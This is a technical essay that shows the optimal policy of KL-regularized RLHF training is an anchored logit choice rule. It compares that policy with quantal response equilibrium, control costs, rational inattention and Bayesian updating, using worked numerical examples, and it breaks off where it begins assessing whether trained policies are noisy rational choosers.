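# KL-Regularized Policies as Noisy Rational Choosers: The Quantal Response View

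## Noisy choice and KL-regularized training: the basic ideas

KL-regularized reinforcement learning is a common way of adjusting a language model after its initial training on text. It trains the model to produce responses that earn a higher numerical score, called the reward, while penalizing the model more the further its behavior departs from that of a fixed earlier model. The behavior that best balances reward against this penalty follows the same formula as quantal response, with a default distribution added. Quantal response is an economic model of people who sometimes choose worse options but choose better ones more often.

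### Noisy choice

A textbook rational agent always takes the option with the highest payoff. Real people are less consistent, and psychologists were the first to build this into a theory. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces the idea to Louis Thurstone in 1927 and Duncan Luce in 1959, whose work grew out of experiments in which subjects compared the intensity of two lights or two sounds. Subjects chose the more intense stimulus more often, but their answers varied when the two were close. A deterministic rule gives the weaker stimulus zero probability of being chosen, however small the difference, so a single contrary answer refutes it.

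Luce started from one restriction, the choice axiom: the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Suppose someone picks coffee twice as often as tea when the menu has only those two. Under the axiom the ratio is still two to one after milk joins the menu, although both probabilities fall. This restriction is enough to fix the form of the choice probabilities, provided none of them is zero. Take any option as a yardstick with strength 1, and let the strength $v$ of every other option be its odds against the yardstick. Since the odds are the same on every menu, the probability of an option must be its share of the total strength:

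$$P(i) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}$$

The simplest economic version uses payoffs as the strengths. Goeree and colleagues point out two defects in it. Negative payoffs would produce negative probabilities, and adding the same amount to every payoff changes the predictions. With payoffs of 1 and 2 the better option has a probability of two thirds, but with payoffs of 11 and 12 it has only 52 percent, although the stakes of the choice are the same. Exponentials remove both defects. The result is the logit rule:

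$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\lambda u_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\lambda u_j)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the payoff of option $i$, and λ, the precision, measures how sensitive choice is to payoff. At λ = 0 every option is equally likely, and as λ grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. The log-odds of one option over another equal λ times the difference in their payoffs. If one of two options is better by 1 unit, its probability is 55 percent at λ = 0.2 and 88 percent at λ = 2. If it is better by 5 units, the probabilities are 73 percent and more than 99.9 percent. Large mistakes are therefore rarer than small ones. The value of λ depends on the units of payoff, so a λ of 2 with payoffs in dollars becomes 0.02 with payoffs in cents.

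The same formula can be reached from another direction. Thurstone supposed that each option makes a momentary impression on the chooser, consisting of a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and that the chooser takes whichever impression is largest. Economists call a model of this kind a random utility model. Thurstone gave the disturbances a normal distribution, which leads to predictions very close to Luce's but not identical. The psychologists Holman and Marley later found a distribution that gives Luce's rule exactly. It is the double exponential, also known as the Gumbel or extreme-value distribution, in which a disturbance falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x/\beta})$. The difference between two independent disturbances of this sort follows a logistic curve, so the first of two options wins with probability

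$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(u_1 - u_2)/\beta)}$$

which is the logit rule with λ = 1/β. The standard deviation of each disturbance is about 1.28β, so a larger β means more noise.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that other distributions predict exactly the same probabilities as the double exponential for choices between pairs. Once the experiment also includes choices among three options, only the double exponential agrees with Luce's axiom. Yellott also gave a more intuitive reason for singling out this distribution. If someone is offered coffee, tea and milk, and then several identical copies of each, the total probability of choosing coffee should presumably be the same both times. Within Thurstone's framework, only double exponential disturbances guarantee this.

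Daniel McFadden brought the model into economics in 1974, in work on problems such as whether commuters travel by car, bus or subway. Psychologists had treated individual choice as inherently probabilistic. McFadden reached the same equation with a different interpretation of the randomness. According to *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of the research behind that year's economics prize, he treated each person's choice as fully determined and attributed the randomness to factors the analyst cannot observe.

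Luce's axiom fails when options are close substitutes, as the economist Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1960. In the usual illustration, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The axiom keeps the odds between car and red bus at one to one, and the two buses are equally attractive, so it implies that a third of commuters would choose each option. In reality, the new bus would take its riders almost entirely from the old one. The plain logit rule has the same weakness, though McFadden and others later developed more general models that allow for close substitutes.

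The models so far describe one person facing fixed payoffs. In a game, each player's payoffs depend on what the others do, so if the others choose noisily, their noise affects which action is best. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended the statistical models of choice to games. They started from Nash equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player instead chooses noisily, taking actions with higher expected payoffs more often, and has correct beliefs about how noisily the others choose.

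Goeree and colleagues give an example that uses payoffs as strengths. Two players each choose between two locations. The first gets congested, so it pays V − p, where V is 5/3 and p is the probability that the other player goes there. The second always pays 0.5. If each player believes that the other goes to the first location with probability 2/3, the payoffs are 1 and 0.5, and this two-to-one ratio gives a choice probability of 2/3. The players' beliefs match their behavior, so this is a QRE. In the Nash equilibrium, both players always go to the first location, because it pays 2/3 even when the other player is certain to be there. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that with the logit rule, QRE approaches Nash equilibrium as the noise shrinks to zero. They also fitted the model to data from laboratory games, and researchers have since used this method to produce many estimates of λ for human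 players.

### Reward from human comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and its output is drawn from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so a language model is a policy whose actions are responses. Initial training fits the policy to a large body of existing text. Developers then want to shift it toward responses that people judge good, but nobody can write down a formula for a good response.

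In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked around a similar problem for simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and marked the better clip in each pair. One neural network, the reward model, learned to assign scores that fit these judgments, while another learned to behave in ways that scored well. About an hour of human feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers had no ready-made reward.

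Turning comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how people compare. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents, each item has a hidden positive strength, and a judge prefers one item to another with a probability equal to its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward $r$ gives

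$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

so the log-odds of the preference equal the difference in reward. This is Luce's rule for a menu of two. Christiano and colleagues noted the connection, and compared the scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points estimates the probability that one player beats the other. Training then searches for the reward function under which the recorded judgments are most probable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this step as maximum-likelihood estimation of a choice model, which is what McFadden's followers do with data on commuters.

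The model describes human judges only approximately. Under Bradley-Terry, the chance of a wrong answer falls toward zero as the difference in quality grows, but Christiano and colleagues found it helpful to assume that a judge answers at random 10 percent of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any preference at 95 percent. Judges also differ from one another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that if they hold conflicting values rather than just noisy versions of one opinion, pooling their comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", and the single score depends on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the answers.

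Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the approach to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on tasks such as continuing a story in a cheerful style or summarizing an article. Their labelers picked the best of four responses, and the reward model's loss function used the logit rule over those four. The judgments were quite noisy. On four-way comparisons for two of the tasks, the researchers agreed with each other only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

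### The penalty

With a reward model in hand, a developer could simply train the policy to produce the responses that score highest. Ziegler and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model. Their objective has become standard, and in words it is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

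Let $\pi$ be the policy in training and $y$ a response drawn from it. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the fixed distribution that the penalty pulls $\pi$ toward, usually the model before reward training. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is the log ratio of their probabilities, averaged under the first distribution.

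Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the new policy gives each with probability 0.5. The log ratio is ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 for A and ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 for B. Averaging these with the new policy's probabilities gives a KL divergence of about 0.22. The divergence would be zero if the two policies were identical. Reversing the order of the two distributions changes the divergence to about 0.19.

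Now let B have a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0. The table compares three policies at two values of β.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (B 20% of the time) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Even split | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Always B | 1.00 | 1.61 | −0.61 | 0.84 |

With the heavy penalty, always giving B, the better response, is the worst of the three policies. The best possible policy gives B about 40 percent of the time under the heavy penalty and almost always under the light one. So perfectly optimizing the objective can produce a policy that often gives the response with the lower reward.

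We can estimate the penalty from sampled responses, without listing every possible one. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β times the log ratio from the reward of each sampled response, and the average of these deductions is the KL term. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy loses about 2.3β of reward, while one that has become less likely gains a little.

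The idea predates 2019. Ziegler and colleagues credited Natasha Jaques and coauthors, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) lists the names those earlier papers used, "conservative fine-tuning" in 2017 and "KL-control" in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It works as an entropy bonus, which discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few responses. It also keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is reliable, because the reward model learns from comparisons between samples of the original model and its scores for very different text are extrapolations. The third reason applied only to the style tasks, where labelers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In one test, the reward came from a classifier that rated how positive a passage was. Runs that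 moved further from the original model reached higher reward, but their writing was less natural, and with no constraint the policy would have eventually produced incoherent text.

None of these reasons has to do with imitating a fallible human chooser. The penalty was a practical safeguard for an imperfect reward.

### Notation and the question

Throughout, the temperature β is the coefficient on the KL penalty and has the same units as reward. A high β keeps the policy near the reference. Precision is the inverse, λ = 1/β, which experimental economists usually report. Notation varies across the literature. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the penalty as β⁻¹ times the KL divergence, so a larger β in their paper moves the policy further from the reference. Other authors use λ for the temperature, and η is used for both temperature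 and precision. Numbers from such papers are converted to the notation used here. β is also separate from a language model's sampling temperature, which divides the model's token scores before a response is drawn.

The logit formula thus enters this kind of training twice. It is first an assumption about the people who compare responses, and it can be wrong about them. It is also a mathematical consequence of the penalty, and in that role it describes the ideal policy whatever the labelers are like. This second role invites a comparison with quantal response. An economist estimates λ from a person's choices and treats it as a fact about that person, whereas a developer picks β before training begins. If the two formulas coincide, what can we infer about a trained model, and about β?

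## Why the optimal KL-regularized policy is a logit choice rule

The two formulas do coincide, and proving it takes only a little calculus. Fix one prompt with finitely many possible responses, and suppose the reference policy gives each of them a positive probability. Written out as sums over responses, the objective for any policy $q$ is

$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

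As a running example, suppose a user asks whether a repair will stop a leak, and the only possible responses are "No", "Yes, partly" and "Yes, fully". The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy is therefore least likely to give the response with the highest reward.

### Deriving the optimum

The probabilities must sum to 1. Lagrange's method handles this constraint by subtracting $\mu\left(\sum_y q(y) - 1\right)$ from the objective, where μ is an unknown constant. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $q(y)$ is zero:

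$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) - \mu = 0$$

Solving for the log ratio and taking exponentials gives

$$q(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}\, e^{-(\mu+\beta)/\beta}$$

The last factor is the same for every response, so all it does is rescale the probabilities. Since they sum to 1, it must equal 1/Z, where Z is the sum of the other two factors over all responses. The optimal policy is therefore

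$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells et al., 2025) gives the same derivation in full. The calculation can ignore the requirement that probabilities cannot be negative, because the derivative grows without limit as $q(y)$ falls toward zero, so the optimal policy gives every response some probability. The objective is also strictly concave (*Advantage Matching*, 2026), so it has only one maximum.

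If the reference policy gives all responses the same probability, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancels, leaving the logit rule with λ = 1/β. The KL penalty then equals a constant minus β times the entropy of the policy, so the developer in effect rewards randomness. For any other reference policy, the optimal policy is an anchored logit rule, which multiplies each option's exponential by its default probability. Machine learning papers usually call this policy a Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. It also has the form of Bayes' rule, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes it as an update with the reference policy as the prior.

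At β = 1, the three weights in the example are 0.6 × 1 = 0.600, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739. They sum to Z = 2.154, and dividing by Z gives probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. "Yes, partly" is now the most likely response, although it has neither the highest reward nor the highest reference probability. The logit rule without a default would give about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

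The table shows the optimal policy at several temperatures. The last column, β log Z, equals the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence.

| β | "No" | "Yes, partly" | "Yes, fully" | Expected reward | KL divergence | β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity (limit) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
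| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Zero (limit) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 2.00 |

The probability of "Yes, partly" first rises and then falls as β decreases. To see why, rewrite the optimum as

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \frac{r(y) - \beta \log Z}{\beta}$$

A response is more likely under the optimal policy than under the reference policy exactly when its reward exceeds β log Z. This threshold is 0.77 at β = 1 and 1.06 at β = 0.5. "Yes, partly" has a reward of 1, so its probability rises above the reference level at β = 1 but falls below it at β = 0.5, even though its reward is twice the average under the reference policy.

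The same equation can be solved for the reward. Any policy that gives every response a positive probability is optimal for a reward equal to β times the log ratio of that policy to the reference, as Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the optimal policy. Since every such policy fits the formula for *some* reward, the fit alone is not evidence of anything. The formula makes a testable prediction only if the reward comes from a source other than the policy, such as the reward model that a developer used in training.

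### What a suboptimal policy loses

There is a shorter proof, which also measures how far any other policy falls short. Solving the last equation for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)) + \beta \log Z$. Substitute this into the objective of an arbitrary policy $q$. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

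The first term does not depend on $q$. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the unique maximizer and β log Z is the highest value that any policy can reach. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this identity in *Soft Policy Optimization* and describe it as the fundamental equation of variational inference in the notation of reinforcement learning. Variational inference methods approximate a complicated probability distribution by minimizing a KL divergence. Maximizing the regularized reward is thus the same as approximating π\*.

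In the example at β = 1, the maximum objective is 0.77. The reference policy's objective is 0.50, and the shortfall of 0.27 equals its KL divergence from π\*. Always responding "Yes, fully" gives a reward of 2 but a KL penalty of 2.30, so its objective is −0.30, a shortfall of 1.07. The logit rule without a default reaches 0.54, barely better than the reference policy, because it is optimal for a uniform reference policy and this one is far from uniform.

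Starting from the optimal policy, moving 5 percentage points of probability from "No" to "Yes, fully" lowers the objective by only about 0.008, or 1 percent of its maximum. A policy can therefore come very close to the maximum while its individual probabilities still differ noticeably from the formula.

The identity also applies when a neural network cannot represent π\* exactly. The best policy it can represent is then the one with the smallest KL(q ‖ π\*). Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, trains a policy toward the same target by fitting the log-ratio equation with least squares. This method and KL minimization have the same solution if the network can represent π\*, but otherwise their solutions can differ because they measure error differently.

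Nobody computes π\* for a real language model by listing every response, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10<sup>470</sup> texts of 100 tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training instead samples responses, scores them with the reward and the penalty, and updates the policy step by step. The formula describes the target of this process, but training may not reach it.

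### The two limits of β

As β grows, every exponential approaches 1, so the optimal policy approaches the reference policy. When β is large, the fractional change in a response's probability, relative to the reference policy, is roughly the difference between its reward and the reference policy's average reward, divided by β. At β = 10 in the example, this approximation gives probabilities of 0.570, 0.315 and 0.115, compared with exact values of 0.569, 0.315 and 0.116.

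As β shrinks toward zero, the response with the highest reward takes over. How small β must be for this depends on the reference policy. The log-odds between two responses are

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}$$

The reference policy makes "Yes, fully" a third as likely as "Yes, partly". With a reward advantage of 1, "Yes, fully" becomes the more likely response once β falls below 1/ln 3, or about 0.91. If it were a million times less likely under the reference policy, β would have to fall below about 0.07. Ratios of this size are common in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a language model usually gives every token some probability, but the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. If a response has a reference probability of exactly zero, any policy that produces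 it has an infinite penalty, so the optimal policy never produces it at any positive β.

The limit as β approaches zero also differs from removing the penalty. Suppose "Yes, partly" and "Yes, fully" both had a reward of 2. Without a penalty, any mixture of the two would be optimal. With even a tiny penalty, the optimal policy keeps them in their original ratio of three to one. Cohen and colleagues studied programming problems where a solution gets a reward of 0 if it passes all the tests and −1 otherwise. At a low β, the optimal policy nearly always produces a correct solution, and it keeps the correct solutions in the same proportions as the reference policy. In their experiments, a method built on these equations beat PPO, a widely used training algorithm, at solving problems within ten attempts. They took this as a sign that the trained policies were more diverse.

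The maximum value of the objective, β log Z, approaches the average reward under the reference policy when β is very large and the highest available reward when β is very small. Cohen and colleagues treat it as a "soft" value because it lies between an average and a maximum.

### Text produced token by token

A language model does not choose a whole response at once. It writes one token, then chooses the next given everything written so far. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio for the response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Averaging over responses from the policy gives

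$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{whole response}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(\text{next token at step } t)\right]$$

Penalizing each token is therefore equivalent to penalizing the complete response, provided that penalties count equally whenever they occur. Reinforcement learning often multiplies rewards and penalties by a discount factor below 1 for each step of delay, which would shrink the penalty for departing from the reference policy as the response goes on. Brown and colleagues note that they always set this factor to 1 when training language models on human feedback.

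To find the optimal token probabilities, work backward from the end of the response. Let $s$ be the prompt and the text so far, and $a$ a possible next token. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the best achievable expected reward after writing $a$, minus the penalties still to come. At each step, the problem is the same as the one already solved for whole responses, with $Q$ in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

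$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s) \exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$$

The state value $V(s)$ corresponds to β log Z. For a finished response, $V$ is its reward. For unfinished text, $Q(s,a)$ equals the value of the text with $a$ added. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) state these regularized Bellman equations in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* for problems that can also have rewards at intermediate steps and random transitions between states.

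Suppose each word in the example is one token. The reference policy starts with "No" 60 percent of the time and "Yes" 40 percent of the time. After "Yes", it continues with "partly" 75 percent of the time and "fully" 25 percent of the time. At β = 1, the value after "Yes" is log(0.75e + 0.25e²) = 1.36. The optimal policy therefore starts with "Yes" 72 percent of the time. After "Yes", it continues with "partly" 52 percent of the time and "fully" 48 percent of the time. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in each answer gives 0.28 for "No", 0.38 for "Yes, partly" and 0.34 for "Yes, fully", the same as before.

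The two calculations agree for any text because the intermediate values cancel. Each token contributes $Q - V$ to the exponent, and the $Q$ of one token is the $V$ of the next step. The sum leaves only the final reward minus the prompt's value, where the prompt's value is β log Z. For "Yes, fully", the log ratios of the two tokens are 0.59 and 0.64, which sum to 1.23, or 2 − 0.77. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) gives the general statement, which holds for an optimal policy, and cautions that a log ratio between arbitrary models need not measure value in this way.

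The policy depends on which action values the logit rule uses. Setting the value of "Yes" to 2, the best reward still reachable, would make the policy start with "Yes" 83 percent of the time, because that value leaves out the KL penalty for making "fully" more likely at the next step. Setting it to 1.25, the average reward if the reference policy finished the response, would give 70 percent. Zhang shows that neither choice solves the regularized Bellman equations in general.

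The whole-response formula and the step-by-step Bellman equations can disagree when outcomes depend on random events outside the model. Suppose a model's only option is to run a program that succeeds half the time, for a reward of 1 on success and 0 on failure. Applying the whole-response formula to complete transcripts at β = 1 would give success a probability of 73 percent, but the model can't change the program's odds. The Bellman equations avoid this mistake by averaging over the program's outcomes at their true probabilities. Zhang makes this point about language models that use tools with random outputs, for which the Bellman equations are correct.

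### Comparison with quantal response in sequential games

McKelvey and Palfrey extended QRE to games with several moves in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). Their agent quantal response equilibrium treats each decision point as if a separate agent made the choice there. Each agent chooses noisily, favoring actions with higher expected payoffs, and takes into account that later choices will be noisy too. In the logit version, every agent follows the logit rule.

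Agent QRE looks much like the token-by-token policy, but the action values differ. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria...* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) sets out the definitions. In agent QRE, the action value is only the expected future payoff, while the KL-regularized action value also subtracts future penalties. In the example, the expected reward after "Yes" is 1.48 and the penalty for the second token is 0.12, which leaves a KL-regularized value of 1.36. An agent QRE with the same default and β would value "Yes" at 1.48 and start with it 74 percent of the time, rather than 72 percent. The gap can be larger in long responses, since every later token can add to the penalty.

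Agent QRE also depends on how a decision is divided into steps. With the same rewards, β = 1 and no default, someone who chooses among all three responses at once has probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the person first chooses between "No" and "Yes" and then between "partly" and "fully", agent QRE gives 0.15, 0.23 and 0.62. Game theory's invariance principle holds that inessential changes like this one should not affect how people play a game. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that agent QRE systematically contradicts this principle, and that its predictions match some experimental findings by Andrew Schotter and coauthors on games that differ only in such ways. The dependence may therefore be an advantage in a model of people. The optimal KL-regularized policy, by contrast, stays the same when the text is divided into different tokens, as long as the reference probabilities of complete responses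 don't change.

The KL-regularized policy is closer to another version of QRE, in which a player chooses noisily among plans for the whole game. When a single writer produces text and no outside events intervene, a plan amounts to a complete response, so the optimal policy is this rule with a default added. Sokota and colleagues note that the plan-based and agent versions generally give different predictions for the same game. So if we estimate λ by fitting agent QRE to people's moves in a sequential game, we can't simply invert it to get the β of a KL-regularized policy that would play the same way.

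## What the randomness in the rule stands for

The anchored logit rule specifies how often a chooser takes each option, but not why the choice varies. Researchers have derived the same probabilities from the effort of avoiding mistakes or acquiring information, from random disturbances to payoffs, and from Bayesian updating. Only some of these derivations involve error, so the formula alone does not make a KL-regularized policy a noisy chooser.

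### Effort to avoid mistakes

*Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2000) describes a person who must make an effort to avoid mistakes when carrying out a decision. The person chooses a probability for each option to maximize expected payoff minus the disutility of this effort, which game theorists call a control cost. The disutility grows as the probabilities move further from a default, which is what happens without any effort. If the disutility is β times the KL divergence from the default, this is the same maximization problem as in KL-regularized training, and its solution is the anchored logit rule.

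Mattsson and Weibull gave an axiomatic characterization of a cost function that has the logit rule as a special case. A simple argument shows why a logarithm is a natural choice. Suppose someone wants to guarantee that the outcome falls within a subset of the options. Assume that the cost depends only on the subset's default probability $p$, falls as $p$ rises, and is the same whether the person narrows the options in one step or in two. For example, narrowing them to a half and then to half of what remains must cost as much as narrowing them directly to a quarter. The cost must then be −β log $p$ for some positive β, which is also what a KL penalty with weight β gives. In the repair example, "Yes, fully" has a reference probability of 0.1, so guaranteeing it costs 2.30β.

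*Logit price dynamics* (Costain and Nakov, 2018) uses control costs to explain why firms change their prices only now and then. A firm in the model has all the information it needs, but working out the best price precisely takes managers' time. That time is proportional to the KL divergence of the firm's choice probabilities from a highly random default, which takes no time. In the benchmark version, firms spend about 0.9 percent of revenue on making decisions and lose another 0.5 percent through badly chosen prices. Eliminating these errors would cost more than the errors do.

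The same algebra applies to a language model, but the penalty does not measure the effort the model needs to choose precisely. It is a term in the developer's training objective and does not apply when the model responds. Once training is over, producing a token takes about the same computation whether the reference policy made it likely or unlikely.

### Random disturbances

Double exponential disturbances produce the plain logit rule, and a shift in the payoffs is enough to add a default. Give each response the score

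$$\frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \varepsilon_y$$

where the disturbances $\varepsilon_y$ are independent and each falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. The chooser takes the response with the highest score.

To find the probability that a response $y$ wins, let $a_y$ be its score without the disturbance. Then $e^{a_y} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, and these terms sum to $Z$. The score of $y$ has density $e^{a_y - t}\exp(-e^{a_y - t})$ at $t$, and each rival $j$ scores below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{a_j - t})$. Multiplying these together and integrating over $t$ gives

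$$P(y \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{a_y - t} \exp(-Z e^{-t})\, dt = \frac{e^{a_y}}{Z} = \pi^*(y)$$

The match is exact for every positive β. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) shifts payoffs by the log of the default in the same way.

In the repair example at β = 1, the scores before the disturbances are −0.51 for "No", −0.20 for "Yes, partly" and −0.30 for "Yes, fully". "Yes, partly" is slightly ahead, so it wins most often. The default gives "No" a head start of 1.79 over "Yes, fully", which offsets most of its disadvantage of 2 in reward.

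The proof does not specify what the disturbances represent. They might be errors in judging the payoffs, day-to-day changes in what the person wants, or, as McFadden held, factors the analyst cannot observe. They can also come from a computer's random number generator, since a standard way to draw a sample is to add double exponential noise to each option's log probability and pick the option with the largest total.

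### Costly information

In a third derivation, the person does not know the payoffs. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, give this person prior beliefs about the possible payoffs and let them investigate anything before choosing. Investigating lowers the person's final payoff in proportion to the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy. This is like subtracting a fixed amount for each yes-or-no question. Matějka and McKay call the constant of proportionality λ, but it acts as a temperature, so the formulas below use β instead.

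Their Theorem 1 gives the probability of choosing option $i$ when the true payoffs are $v$:

$$P_i(v) = \frac{P_i^0 \exp(v_i/\beta)}{\sum_j P_j^0 \exp(v_j/\beta)}$$

The default $P_i^0$ is the probability of choosing $i$ before any investigation, averaged over the payoffs the person considers possible. The person behaves like someone who knows the payoffs and chooses noisily, although the errors come from incomplete information. If the options look the same to the person beforehand, the default is uniform and the rule is the plain logit.

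The default is part of the solution. The person chooses it to maximize the expected value of $\beta \log \sum_j P_j^0 \exp(v_j/\beta)$, which is β log Z averaged over the possible payoffs. Every option with a positive default probability must then satisfy a normalization condition:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\left[\frac{\exp(v_i/\beta)}{\sum_j P_j^0 \exp(v_j/\beta)}\right] = 1$$

Multiplying both sides by $P_i^0$ shows what this means: the probability of choosing $i$, averaged over the possible payoffs, must equal its default.

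This example simplifies one from Matějka and McKay. A train has a known payoff of 0.6. A bus has a payoff of 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, and the traveler considers these equally likely. Solving the condition gives the following probabilities of taking the bus.

| Price of information β | Default | If the bus is fast | If the bus is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 9% | 13% | 5% |
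| Above about 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the price of information rises, the traveler learns less and also relies on a different default. Above a price of about 1.2, investigating isn't worthwhile, and the traveler always takes the train.

In KL-regularized training, by contrast, the reference policy stays the same whatever β the developer picks. The optimal policy would fit the information account only if its average over the possible rewards equaled the reference policy, and nothing in the training objective ensures this. Costain and Nakov cite a result by Steiner, Stewart and Matějka that a rational inattention problem with repeated decisions is equivalent to a control cost problem with an optimally chosen default. A policy trained toward a fixed reference therefore corresponds more closely to the control cost model.

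### Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* derives the rule without assuming that a chooser misjudges payoffs. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result. Here the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and the optimal policy is the posterior. The "evidence" is the assumption that the response is optimal according to the reward.

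On this view, the penalty helps define the goal of training. Without it, the model would produce only the highest-scoring text and lose the variety of its original distribution, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The paper's evidence is that reward maximization without the penalty leads to degenerate text, while some methods that minimize a divergence from a target distribution work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning.

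*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* calls this likelihood a pseudo-likelihood. At β = 1, its value for "Yes, fully" is 7.39, which cannot be a probability. But only the ratios between responses matter, so we can divide all the values by the largest one and treat the results as probabilities of acceptance. We draw a response from the reference policy. We accept "Yes, fully" every time, "Yes, partly" 37 percent of the time and "No" 14 percent of the time, and draw again after each rejection. The accepted responses follow the optimal policy exactly. This procedure filters samples and involves no attempt to pick the best response.

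The Bayesian reading does not determine β. A true likelihood would come from a model of how the evidence arises, but here the developer sets its strength. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* acknowledges that its perspective gives limited guidance on settings like β. The Bayesian reading also does not explain Bai and coauthors' experimental finding that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

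Control theorists had also found the exponential form before developers applied it to language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and describes the later language model research as largely an independent rediscovery.

### Is the policy a noisy rational chooser?

The case for treating a trained policy as a noisy rational chooser can be set out in four lines:

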